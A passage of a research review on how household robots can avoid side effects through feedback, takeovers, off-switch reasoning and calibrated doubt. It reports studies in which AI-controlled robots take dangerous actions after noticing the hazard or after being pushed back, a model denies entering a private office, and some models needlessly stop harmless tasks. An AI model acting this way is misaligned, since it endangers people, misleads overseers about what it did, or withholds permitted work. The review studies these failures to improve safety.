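Since each kind of feedback has a different weakness, a robot could use several. Anand and Saisubramanian have the robot choose among them using *active learning*, in which the learner selects the examples a person labels. Their robot can use approval, corrections and demonstrations, and it can also ask which of two actions is safer or how severe a side effect is.

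The robot first sorts situations into groups with similar features, such as "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor", and asks about at least one situation from each group. In later rounds, it asks more about the groups where the latest feedback differed most from its predictions.

It then chooses the form of feedback f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (D(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / n(f))

Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person responds to a request for feedback of form f, and C(f) is the effort it takes. D(f) is how much the robot's model still differed from the person's feedback after it last learned from this form, so a small D means the robot learned well. The second part favours forms the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the number of the current round and n(f) is how many times the person has given feedback of form f.

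Suppose the owner answers 90 per cent of approval requests, each request takes an effort of 1, and D is 0.6. The first part of the score for approval is then 1.5. The owner agrees to supervise and correct the robot only 40 per cent of the time, with an effort of 3, but D is 0.2, so the first part of the score for correction is 0.67. In the tenth round, after eight approvals and one correction, the second part adds 0.54 for approval and 1.52 for correction. The totals are 2.04 for approval and 2.18 for correction, so the robot asks the owner to watch and correct it.

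In four simulated settings, this method reduced side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always choosing the easiest form of feedback and always choosing the form most likely to get a reply. In a simulated city where the robot could not avoid all damage to grass, its trips had an average cost of about 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in a task with vases, which supports letting the robot choose as it goes.

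For a household, the weakest assumption is that the chance of a reply never changes with the time or the situation. An owner who corrects the robot at noon will not do it at three in the morning. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that the robot already knows these chances and the effort involved, and that feedback arrives immediately.

### Learning from takeovers

In a related line of research, people take over the robot's controls instead of labelling its actions. This work builds on *imitation learning*, in which a robot learns to copy examples of a person doing the task. A robot trained only on good examples tends to drift into situations that none of them covered, and its errors then build up. Takeovers provide examples from those situations.

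Kelly and colleagues' method is *human-gated*, meaning that the person decides when to take over. The software drives until the person sees danger and takes the wheel. The person then steers back to safety and returns control. The software records only what the person did during the takeover and trains on those examples as well as the original ones.

The takeovers also help determine how much doubt is too much. Kelly and colleagues train several neural networks on the same task and measure doubt by how much the networks' outputs disagree. They log this doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of the log, because later takeovers involve software closer to the final version. They use this average as the threshold.

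A simulation tested the threshold by starting the car in situations where doubt was below or above it. The car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from the low-doubt starts and 7.5 from the high-doubt starts. On a real car avoiding simulated obstacles, the software trained on takeovers had no collisions and never left the road, while software trained only on examples had one collision and left the road six times. The real-car results are encouraging, but the test was too short to be conclusive.

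Someone has to watch a human-gated robot constantly. With a *robot-gated* method, the robot decides when to hand over control. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have it do so if either of two measures is too high:

- novelty, which is how much several versions of its control software disagree about what to do
- risk, which is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task from here

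The supervisor sets a budget for handovers, such as 1 per cent of time steps. The robot then sets each threshold so that only 1 per cent of the situations it has already visited exceed it. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot handed over control because of novelty in 1.15 per cent of steps and because of risk in 0.79 per cent.

After training, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for the human-gated method. Its success fell to 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either of its two measures. But the supervisor also steered more, averaging 43.6 actions per training run compared with 20.3 for the human-gated method, so the better result may partly reflect more teaching. In another study, 10 people each looked after three simulated robots. They completed an average of 9.2 tasks with the robot-gated method and 5.1 when they had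 to decide for themselves when to step in.

This success does not extend to most side effects, because risk here means the risk of failing the task. Driving over the rug does not make the robot less likely to reach its charger. Novelty may not help either if the robot has often crossed the rug with dry wheels. The robot would therefore have no reason to hand over control, though an owner standing in the hall might well take it.

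Robot-gated systems can also learn to imitate a person's judgment about when to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) takes this approach in simulated driving, where the software's uncertainty did not match when a supervisor would have taken over. A fixed uncertainty threshold also does not adjust as the software improves. A robot that learned from an owner's takeovers near rugs could in principle ask for help near rugs later, even when it estimated a high chance of completing the task.

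### When people really step in

Researchers usually test these methods with a simulated supervisor that typically steps in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this rule against eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, recording about 40,000 time steps in which a person had control.

The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What set the takeovers apart was that progress had stalled. If V(s) is how well placed the robot is to finish the task from situation s, a better model of the supervisor is

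chance of stepping in = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

where α is greater than β and δ is the least progress that the person tolerates. With this model as the supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods in the same order as they did in tests with real people.

Under this model, an owner is relatively unlikely to stop a robot that crosses the rug by the quickest route, because the robot is making good progress. The study is a reason to doubt that people react to each bad action as it happens. It does not prove that owners would behave as the model predicts, because its participants were helping the robot finish its task and had no rug to protect.

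People also performed worse during takeovers than in full demonstrations, and they often used a different technique from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as examples of mixed quality.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a takeover as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for what the person did, and it also practises the task and learns from whether it succeeds. It keeps a separate estimate of success without the bonus, because otherwise the bonus would also reward the actions that led up to the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into situations where a person has to take over.

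On real robot arms, this method had a 10 to 50 per cent higher success rate than competing methods and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half of its 30 attempts with this method and never succeeded with the best competing one.

A robot can discover that a correction about its task was wrong by practising and checking whether it succeeds, for example whether the bottle is in the pocket. It has no such check for side effects, because practice can't show it whether the owner minds a damp track. If a correction about the rug is wrong, nothing in the robot's later experience will fix it.

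### Why an uncertain robot gains from letting people stop it

A robot that puts its task above all else has a reason to avoid interruptions, since being stopped prevents it from finishing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how the robot's uncertainty about what people want can remove that reason.

In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Let U be the value of the plan to the person, which only the person knows, and let π(U) be the chance that they allow it. The value of switching off is 0. What the robot gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

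Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. If the person allows good plans and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

In the earlier rug example, crossing is worth 10 if it leaves no mark that the owner minds and −90 if it does. If the chance of such a mark is 5 per cent, crossing at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average. Waiting for an owner who always decides correctly is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, so the robot gains 4.5 by letting the owner stop it.

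The gain shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner stops only half of the harmful crossings and also stops 20 per cent of the harmless ones, waiting is worth 5.35. If the owner instead stops 30 per cent of the harmless ones, waiting is worth 4.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. An overconfident robot that is certain the crossing is harmless also expects to gain nothing by waiting, and to lose if the owner ever stops it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

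The argument also weakens if the robot and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. If the assistant always waits for permission, the average payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if it waits only with the newer code and immediately runs the older code, which does little damage on the wrong system. Likewise, an owner who does not know that the robot's wheels have dried may stop a harmless crossing. If the robot could tell the owner everything it knows, it could safely leave the decision to the owner, but Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can make the robot defer less under the best strategy.

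Neth (2025) raises two more basic objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot might not value learning what people want, and even one that does might not be certain of learning it correctly.

A more practical difference for household robots is that the robot in the game waits until the person decides, while under the fourth view it acts until somebody interrupts it. An absent owner then has the same effect as one who approves. If the owner is in the hall for only half of the crossings, but always stops a harmful one when there, the gain falls from 4.5 to 2.25. If the owner is never there, the gain is zero. The game therefore supports announcing a plan and waiting more than it supports carrying on until someone objects.

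### What silence means

The corrections method records every uninterrupted action as acceptable, but an owner who would object may not speak up. They may be upstairs, look up a second too late, or see the robot crossing the rug without realising that its wheels are wet.

How much the robot can learn from silence depends on how likely an objection was. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the owner minds wet wheels on the rug. The owner sees 30 per cent of crossings and, if they mind, stops 80 per cent of those they see. An owner who minds would then interrupt only 24 per cent of crossings. After one crossing without an interruption, the chance that the owner minds is

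0.5 × 0.76 / (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5) = 0.43

which is barely less than before. After ten such crossings it is 6 per cent, but by then there may be ten tracks on the rug. If the owner watched every time and caught 95 per cent of harmful crossings, one silent crossing would be enough to reduce the chance to 5 per cent. The corrections method records the same penalty of 0 in both cases.

Even ten occasions without an objection are weak evidence that the owner doesn't mind if the owner was silent for the same reason each time. For example, an owner who is always out when the robot mops has never had the chance to object.

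Late interruptions cause a different error. If the owner shouts when the robot is already halfway across the rug, the robot records its next step as bad and the earlier steps onto the rug as acceptable. RLIF, another method of learning from interventions, penalises the moment when the person intervenes, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). This can also penalise the wrong moment, because the takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded followed a stretch of poor progress rather than one bad step.

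A robot can instead estimate when people would normally intervene and use that to interpret their silence. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes MILE, a method that models how people decide to intervene and learns from both their interventions and their silences. For the home robot, such a model would need to include whether anyone was in the hall. A camera could help with that, but the robot can't be sure what the owner thinks from where they are looking. One form of feedback that Anand and Saisubramanian tested treats an action as acceptable if its result lies where the person is looking. This makes sense in a video game, where players look where they want to go, but the owner may be staring at the rug in the hall because they are alarmed.

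The carton is an even harder case, because a worker who doesn't know it contains glassware won't stop the robot from pushing it, however closely they watch. Asking has an advantage over waiting for an interruption here, because the question may prompt the worker to open the carton.

Finally, an interruption often comes after the harm has started. An owner who shouts on seeing a wet track can still save most of the rug and teach the robot something for next time, but a worker who shouts on hearing glass break is too late to prevent the damage. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

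### Slower movement, announcements and two gates

One reply is to slow the robot down so that people have more time to interrupt it. If the owner takes two seconds to react and the robot travels at half a metre per second, it leaves a metre of wet track before it stops. At a tenth of that speed, it leaves 10 centimetres. The robot could slow down only when it is about to change something that nobody has said it may change, such as whether the rug is clean. That works for a rug, but a fragile carton may fall however gently the robot pushes it.

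The robot can also show people what it is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the supervisor of a robot arm a headset that displayed the arm's planned path in the room. The preview showed the next 1.5 seconds of movement and updated every half second. If the path looked wrong, the supervisor took over before the arm followed it. The robot then learned to prefer the supervisor's actions to its own plan.

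After five training runs with corrections, robots trained this way succeeded in 70.3 per cent of trials on average, compared with 44.0 per cent for the human-gated method without a preview. With a second type of control software, the figures were 76.9 and 57.8 per cent. The preview alone did not explain the gain. When the robot simply copied the supervisor's corrections, the preview improved success on two of four tasks, made no difference on one and reduced it on another. When the robot also learned from its rejected plans, success was higher with the preview on all four tasks:

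| Task | Without preview | With preview |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 36% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 16% | 40% |

For preventing side effects, the most important advantage is that the robot can learn from a bad plan before carrying it out, which can prevent even the first spill. *Training in Deployment* mentions another system, RoboPocket, that shows people the robot's predicted path and collects corrections without moving the robot. However, few owners would wear a headset while the robot mops, and a line showing the path doesn't show that the wheels are wet. The robot could instead say aloud, "I'm about to cross the rug, and my wheels are wet." This is less of a burden than a question because owners who don't mind can ignore it. But if the robot then goes ahead unless someone objects, it is still treating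 silence as consent, and an owner who is out of earshot would still end up with a damaged rug.

Designers can also combine the two gates, so that the person can interrupt at any time and the robot asks when it is in doubt. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Confidence-Based Autonomy, and object that the robot's requests switch control back and forth, which can make people steer worse. This problem is serious in a moving car but minor for a robot that can stop at the edge of a rug. *UniIntervene++* leaves most interventions to a second piece of software, which learns when to step in and what to do, with human takeovers as a backup.

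The robot's own doubts and the owner's interruptions together prevent more harm than either does alone. If the robot's doubts would stop 60 per cent of harmful crossings and the owner would stop 24 per cent, and the two are independent, 30 per cent get through instead of 40 or 76. But both can fail at once. At night, nobody is in the hall to stop a robot that has no doubts about the rug. In the carton example, the worker may be present but, like the robot, unaware of the glassware. Locking unlabelled cartons until somebody has looked inside would prevent that accident, but the robot would have to ask.

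## Whether a robot's doubts track real danger

The first three views all depend on the robot becoming doubtful when it nears the rug with wet wheels, but not with dry ones. The robot can fail by not perceiving the hazard, for example because its camera doesn't show that the wheels are wet, or by perceiving the hazard and driving on without asking. Better sensors help only with the first problem. Several tests from 2026 help distinguish the two, although most used simulated robots or still photographs.

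### The same model in text and in control of a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tests the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded safely and honestly when the researchers described the situations in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

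In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 later denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. An owner who finds a mark on the rug may therefore not learn the cause by asking the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures are not real-world rates. The results still show that a safe answer in text is weak evidence of safe behaviour in a robot.

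*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is a benchmark that examines the steps between text and robot control. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless-sounding order with a hazard in the scene. In one, a person clearing a kitchen wants a knife moved off the chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. In another, the robot is told to put everything that needs cooling into a laboratory fridge meant for reagents, and one of the items is a Salmonella culture. The order never mentions the hazard, but the model always receives information that reveals it, such as a label or a laboratory record. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

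Alt ran every task in six settings. In the simplest, the model read a description and said what an imagined robot should do. In the most realistic, it controlled a simulated arm, giving one command at a time and receiving new camera images as it went. If the model declined, a scripted operator objected up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Six models attempted each task ten times in each setting.

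Unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent of runs in the simplest setting to 47 per cent with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for the rise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90 per cent. Across all six models, the knife ended up in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when the model gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when it worked step by step.

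The other three models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10 per cent of runs in any setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 11 to 31 per cent. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a large gap for Claude models, which seems to conflict with this result, but they tested a different version of Fable in different scenarios. Alt also made sure that the model's input always contained the sign of danger. A model that misunderstands its surroundings would do worse where it has to find that sign itself.

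Openly harmful orders are a different problem, because the person giving them already wants the harm. Downing (2026) reported on tests that included stabbing a baby doll, in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared refusals of openly harmful orders in text, in simulation and on a real robot.

### Hazards that the model noticed

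In 73 per cent of the unsafe runs, the model had identified the hazard in its output or reasoning before the robot acted. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid. It noted in its reasoning that this would produce chlorine gas and that the hazard was worth flagging, but it planned to pour first and mention the gas in its final report.

The share was lower in the two step-by-step settings, at 55 per cent, and in 32 per cent of the unsafe runs in those settings the model did not mention the hazard at all. Some of this difference may come from incomplete records of the models' reasoning. The open-weight models' reasoning was visible in full, Claude's only in summary and the GPT models' hardly ever, so the models may have noticed hazards more often than Alt could count.

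Many of the unsafe actions followed a correct refusal. In the Salmonella culture task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked up the item's record, found the hazard and declined. The operator replied that the item only had to stay cold until morning and that the fridge was fine, and the model complied in nine of its ten runs. Of all the models that gave way, 74 per cent did so at this first reassurance, before the operator claimed any authority.

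Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest case of a model that had the right doubts but dropped them after pushback. In 220 step-by-step runs, it carried out the dangerous order only twice when first given it, but 54 more times after pushback. The GPT models never gave in across 1,131 runs with pushback. A home robot that behaved like Fable would probably stop at the rug, mention its wet wheels, and then cross if the owner, who hadn't listened, said "it'll be fine".

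Alt suggests that an override should count only if the person acknowledges the specific hazard. The owner would have to say that a wet track on the rug is acceptable, not just "go ahead." Alt also suggests a separate monitor that checks each pour or placement against the available records. Both measures take the decision away from a model that has detected a danger but is likely to continue anyway.

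A designer could go further and have the robot ask whenever its planning text mentions a possible harm. This rule would have triggered a question in most of Alt's unsafe runs. The number of needless questions is unknown, because Alt recorded whether models detected a hazard only for runs that ended in an unsafe action. If the text also mentions possible stains whenever the robot carries a glass of water, the robot will ask its owner a question each time.

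### Doubt where there is no danger

A robot that refused everything would have scored perfectly on the dangerous tasks, so Alt added harmless versions, in which the culture was sterile and a wooden spoon replaced the knife. In the step-by-step settings, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20 per cent of these harmless tasks incomplete and GPT-6 Astra 28 per cent, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for the other four models. However, 37 per cent of the incomplete runs followed a failed movement, so not all of them were due to caution.

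The GPT models stopped needlessly mostly in the laboratory, where they often asked how to dispose of harmless liquids. They left only 4 to 6 per cent of the harmless household tasks undone. In Alt's kitchen, then, whether they hesitated was a fairly good guide to whether an order was dangerous.

For ten of the eleven tasks, Alt also built a version with a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. This resembles the rug with a detour around it. The table shows what the models did in the step-by-step settings.

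| Model | Unsafe action | Safe route | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

In most of the GPT models' runs, a person would have to step in even though the robot could have finished safely alone. When there was a safe route, Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 3 per cent of runs, far less often than when there was none. Alt suggests that some unsafe actions come from a drive to complete the task, which a detour satisfies. If so, a robot that plans its detour before it reaches the rug should be safer than one that considers only crossing or stopping.

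These results are encouraging for the strongest models, but they concern serious and fairly obvious dangers. Alt deliberately left out hazards that are minor or uncertain. A damp track on a rug is minor, and the danger from the unlabelled carton is uncertain. A model that reliably refuses to make chlorine gas may therefore still drive across the rug.

### How planners turn doubt into a plan

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested orders that a robot should not carry out as given. They generated 6,069 orders in eight categories from 1,250 photographs of robot and household scenes. Some refer to an object that isn't there, or to one of several identical objects. Others are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or depend on a preference the robot doesn't know, such as "my favorite drink". The researchers counted asking for clarification as abstaining.

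The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 per cent of the orders. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2 per cent. The models did best when the object was missing, abstaining 41.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.6 per cent when several objects fitted the description.

Yeke and colleagues then had a language model sort GPT-5.4's failures by what had gone wrong. These are some of the largest groups:

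| What the planner did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Picked one of several possible targets | 964 |
| Treated an uncertain object as confirmed | 702 |
| Invented a target | 430 |
| Planned to search, assuming it would find the object | 287 |
| Planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something it had no sensor for | 188 |
| Turned contradictory demands into an ordinary plan | 180 |
| Assumed the state of an object without checking | 134 |

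The last group is the closest to a side effect. A robot that assumes the carton is empty, or that its wheels have dried, is treating a convenient guess as fact. Its plan then leaves out the doubt, so a rule that checks the plan for signs of uncertainty will miss it.

Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning effort, perhaps because they used the extra steps to find workarounds. Model size made little difference. Designers therefore shouldn't expect a robot to become more cautious just because it reasons longer before it moves.

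Instructions helped far more. On a sample of 1,000 orders, Yeke and colleagues gave the models a policy on when to abstain and one example from each category. Abstention rose from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Much of the original failure evidently came from how the models interpreted their task. But every order in the benchmark calls for abstaining, so these figures can't show whether the new instructions also made the planners abstain on ordinary requests.

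The benchmark covers ambiguous and infeasible orders rather than side effects, and its models are older than the ones Alt tested. It supports the limited conclusion that a planner without explicit permission to stop tends to produce a plan. "Return to your charger" gives a planner even less reason to stop, because the order is clear and feasible.

### Confidence that follows the layout of the question

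A robot's stated confidence might still be a usable warning. Pathak and Krishna, whose threshold for asking was a 0.588 chance of being right, tested this with six open vision-language models of modest size (7 to 16 billion parameters). They made a simulated robot arm fail from causes they had chosen, then showed each model eight camera images and asked it to pick the cause from a list, which included an option to say the cause could not be determined.

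The order of the options largely explained why three of the models at first seemed cautious and three seemed reckless. In every case of an object slipping from the gripper, Qwen2.5-VL refused to give a diagnosis when the refusal option came last. When that option came first, the model refused in only 3 to 6 per cent of these cases, and it picked the second option in 33 of 35.

Cosmos-Reason2's refusals depended on where the refusal option was listed. When it came first, the model refused every case of slipping, which the images hardly explain, but only 3 to 25 per cent of the cases where the robot could not find an object, which the images explain well. When it came last, the model refused nearly all cases of both kinds. Anyone who had tested only the first order would have seen roughly the right pattern and concluded that the model could tell when the images explained a failure.

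The models' stated confidence was no better at indicating whether their answers were right. In every case of slipping, Qwen2.5-VL gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. When the researchers removed the refusal option, the numbers varied a little more but were still unrelated to whether the answer was right.

How often the models asked also depended little on how burdensome a question was. Pathak and Krishna told them that a question was 1, 3, 6 or 10 times as burdensome as a retry. Given the accuracy of the two models they studied most closely on slipping objects, a robot should ask at the two lower levels and act at the two higher ones. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every level. Llama 3.2 asked in 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even at the lower levels, where it should always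 have asked.

Telling a model the rule did not solve this. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 89 per cent of cases when the prompt gave only the costs, but in 11 per cent when the prompt also told it to ask whenever its chance of being right was below the threshold. It compared the threshold with its usual confidence of 100 and concluded that it didn't need to ask. A correct rule can therefore make a robot less safe if it relies on the model's own estimate of the probability.

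The questions themselves were poorly chosen. The two models studied in detail never simply asked what had gone wrong. They mostly asked about causes they already favoured, and at most 14 per cent of the questions in any group concerned the cause the model was least sure of. At the rug, such a robot might ask the owner to confirm that the charger is in the hall.

Pathak and Krishna's findings come from small open models diagnosing failures that had already happened. They did not test frontier models, and Alt's results suggest that some of those recognise serious hazards much more reliably. Pathak and Krishna's findings are still relevant to cheaper robots, which may well run small models on board.

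### What each sensor can reveal

A model may miss something because its sensor data doesn't contain the necessary information. To check for this, Pathak and Krishna trained small classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to predict the cause of each failure from one sensor's data. If a simple classifier succeeds, that sensor's data must contain the information.

When an object slipped, the cause was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier using force measurements from the wrist and gripper identified which with an accuracy of 0.99. No classifier using camera images did better than 0.55, even with a large pretrained vision model or a network trained on video. Always guessing the most common cause would have scored 0.35. When the robot could not find an object, a classifier using only images identified the cause with an accuracy of 0.91, because bad lighting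 or an obstruction is visible.

Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the simulator's images don't show weight, grip or friction. A real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. Still, the result shows that a vision system can lack the decisive fact no matter how well it reasons. For example, its camera may not see that the wheels under the robot's body are wet.

The researchers accepted a score only if it passed three checks. Accuracy had to drop to chance when they scrambled the labels, hold up with new camera angles and table colours, and come from simulation runs that the classifier had not trained on. For a third kind of failure, in placing an object into a container, the image classifier scored 0.998 but fell to 0.605 with new camera angles, because it had learned where the container stood in the picture. A rug detector that works perfectly in one test flat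 may likewise have learned where the hall is.

Whether a model notices a hazard can depend on whether it gets a written description or images. In one of Alt's tasks, the robot has to fetch a mug that is only a picture on a monitor, and trying to grasp it damages the screen. The models acted unsafely in 50 of 60 runs when a written sensor log placed the mug "on the screen", and in 30 when they got camera images. The order was reversed for a candle under a curtain, with 14 unsafe runs when the log stated how high the curtain hung and 30 when the model had to judge the height from images. A robot with both sources would have a better chance of noticing either hazard.

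### Consulting another sensor before a person

Pathak and Krishna also gave the models the force measurements as ten lines of text. Four of the six then diagnosed slipping objects with accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the best fixed guess. Qwen2.5-VL beat that guess only when it also had the images, and Cosmos-Reason2 never did. Much of the models' apparent inability came from missing information, although they still used the data far less effectively than the small classifier did.

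Qwen2.5-VL is right 31 per cent of the time from images alone and 51 per cent with force data added. In the earlier example, reading a sensor carries a penalty of 0.5 and a wrong repair a penalty of 10. If the force data takes one sensor reading and every wrong answer leads to a wrong repair, adding the data lowers the expected penalty from 6.9 to 5.4.

| What the robot does after an object slips | Expected cost |
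|---|---|
| Acts on the images | 7.9 |
| Reads the force data, then acts | 6.4 |
| Asks a person, if a question costs 3 | 5.5 |
| Asks a person, if a question costs 6 | 8.5 |
| Lets the small classifier read the force data, then acts | 1.6 |

Asking is better when the person is easy to reach, and using the sensor is better when the person is busy. In the last row, which matters most for a designer, a simple program that reads the right instrument does better than both the general model and the person, who in this calculation names the true cause only 80 per cent of the time.

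The robot also has to understand the person's reply. When the scripted person named the cause in the same terms as the list, Qwen2.5-VL ended up right in 79 per cent of the cases where it asked. When the person instead described what they had seen, such as the object repeatedly sliding out of the fingers, the figure fell to 54 per cent. Cosmos3-Nano's figure fell from 77 to 48 per cent, while those of the other two models tested fell much less. A sensor reading avoids this kind of misunderstanding if the software interprets it in a fixed way.

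Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, apply the same idea to a robot that can move its camera. They distinguish between information the robot lacks because it hasn't seen enough and information that only the user has. A new viewpoint can reveal the text on a package, but not which medicine the user wants. At each step, a vision-language model (Qwen3.7-Plus) decides whether to look from another position, ask the user or select an object.

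They compared this method with three others that kept the camera still: one guessed, and two asked questions. Each method tried each of nine tabletop scenes once with a real arm, for a total of 36 trials. In three scenes, the deciding detail was hidden, too small to read or otherwise unclear in the first image. The robot that moved its camera found the detail in all three, the guessing robot was right once, and the other two had to get the answer from the user. In two other scenes, the object lay outside the first image. Only the robot that moved its camera found it, because questions about visible objects could not lead the others to one they had never seen.

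Looking first also improved the questions the robot still had to ask. In a scene with several medicines, the robot read the packages and asked about the medicines by name, whereas a robot with a fixed camera had to ask about their appearance. Looking first would also help at the rug, where the robot may be able to check whether its wheels are wet and whether the rug is wool. It can't check whether the owner minds, but it can mention the wet wheels and the wool when it asks.

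The trials made only one attempt per scene, so they show that the method can work but not how often. They also concern which object a person means, so the order itself gave the robot a reason to look. An order like "return to your charger" gives a robot no reason to inspect its wheels. A designer can get around this by making such checks routine, for example by having the robot read a moisture sensor whenever the floor surface changes. The warehouse robot could check the other sides of every carton for markings before touching it, as long as it can move into position without pushing anything.

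### What calibration can repair

Defenders of the second and third views can point out that raw confidence was never supposed to be enough. Calibration adjusts a robot's confidence scores to match how often it is right, and good evidence shows that this works. CATWAY's calibrated gate reduced losses on household instructions for Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, and KnowNo's conformal sets met their targets with PaLM 2. After Pathak and Krishna calibrated their own image classifier for slipping objects, its average output probability was 0.57 and its accuracy was 0.55.

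Calibration can correct a robot's risk estimates, but it can't help the robot distinguish between situations that look the same to it. Suppose that 5 of every 100 crossings would leave a mark the owner minds, and the robot estimates the chance at 1 per cent every time. If the penalty is 1 for asking a question, 100 for leaving a mark and 10 for losing a trip, the robot should ask only when the chance is above about 1.1 per cent, so it never asks. After calibration, it estimates the chance at 5 per cent every time and asks about all 100 crossings, because it still can't tell which 5 would leave a mark.

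Now add a moisture sensor that picks out 10 of the crossings, including all 5 harmful ones. The robot asks only about those.

| What the robot has to go on | Questions per 100 crossings | Expected loss per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated confidence, always the same | 0 | 5.0 |
| Calibrated confidence, always the same | 100 | 1.5 |
| Calibrated confidence and a moisture sensor | 10 | 0.6 |

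Calibration alone prevents most of the loss, so it is worth doing even with a poor signal. But it prevents that loss by making the robot ask every time, and this calculation assumes that the hundredth question is no more of a burden than the first.

A model's answer probabilities may be a useful signal of its accuracy even when its stated confidence is not. Once Pixtral had the force data, the probability it gave its chosen answer correlated with whether the answer was right, at 0.50, while its stated confidence correlated negatively, at −0.44. Asking in the cases with the lowest answer probabilities captured 56 per cent of the savings possible with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong. None of the other models compared this way captured more than 8 per cent. A designer therefore has to test each model, and should check its answer probabilities as well as its stated confidence.

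In CATWAY, Derner got a more useful signal by adding ratings to the model's votes. For side effects, a designer would need a rating that rises when the robot's wheels are wet, and enough labelled crossings to learn what each rating level means.

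## What too many and too few questions do to people

A robot that asks before every crossing can keep the rug clean only if people pay as much attention to its hundredth question as to its first. Well before that, they may get annoyed or start saying yes without looking at the wheels. If the robot never asks, people find the track on the rug and stop trusting the robot.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys about imagined robots and from short laboratory sessions. People's survey answers may not match what they do when a robot interrupts them, and neither kind of study shows how they would behave after a month of questions.

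### What people say they would accept

In *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car, with 183 respondents for each. Respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that endangered nobody, but they wanted the machine to minimize them. They were also willing to help by giving feedback or rearranging their surroundings. Their trust fell if the machine did not reduce its side effects over time.

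By that account, an owner would forgive one damp track but not repeated ones. That is a reason for the robot to ask at least once, since one answer can prevent many later tracks. Survey respondents' stated willingness to help is weaker evidence, because they could agree without having to leave a meal to inspect a robot's wheels.

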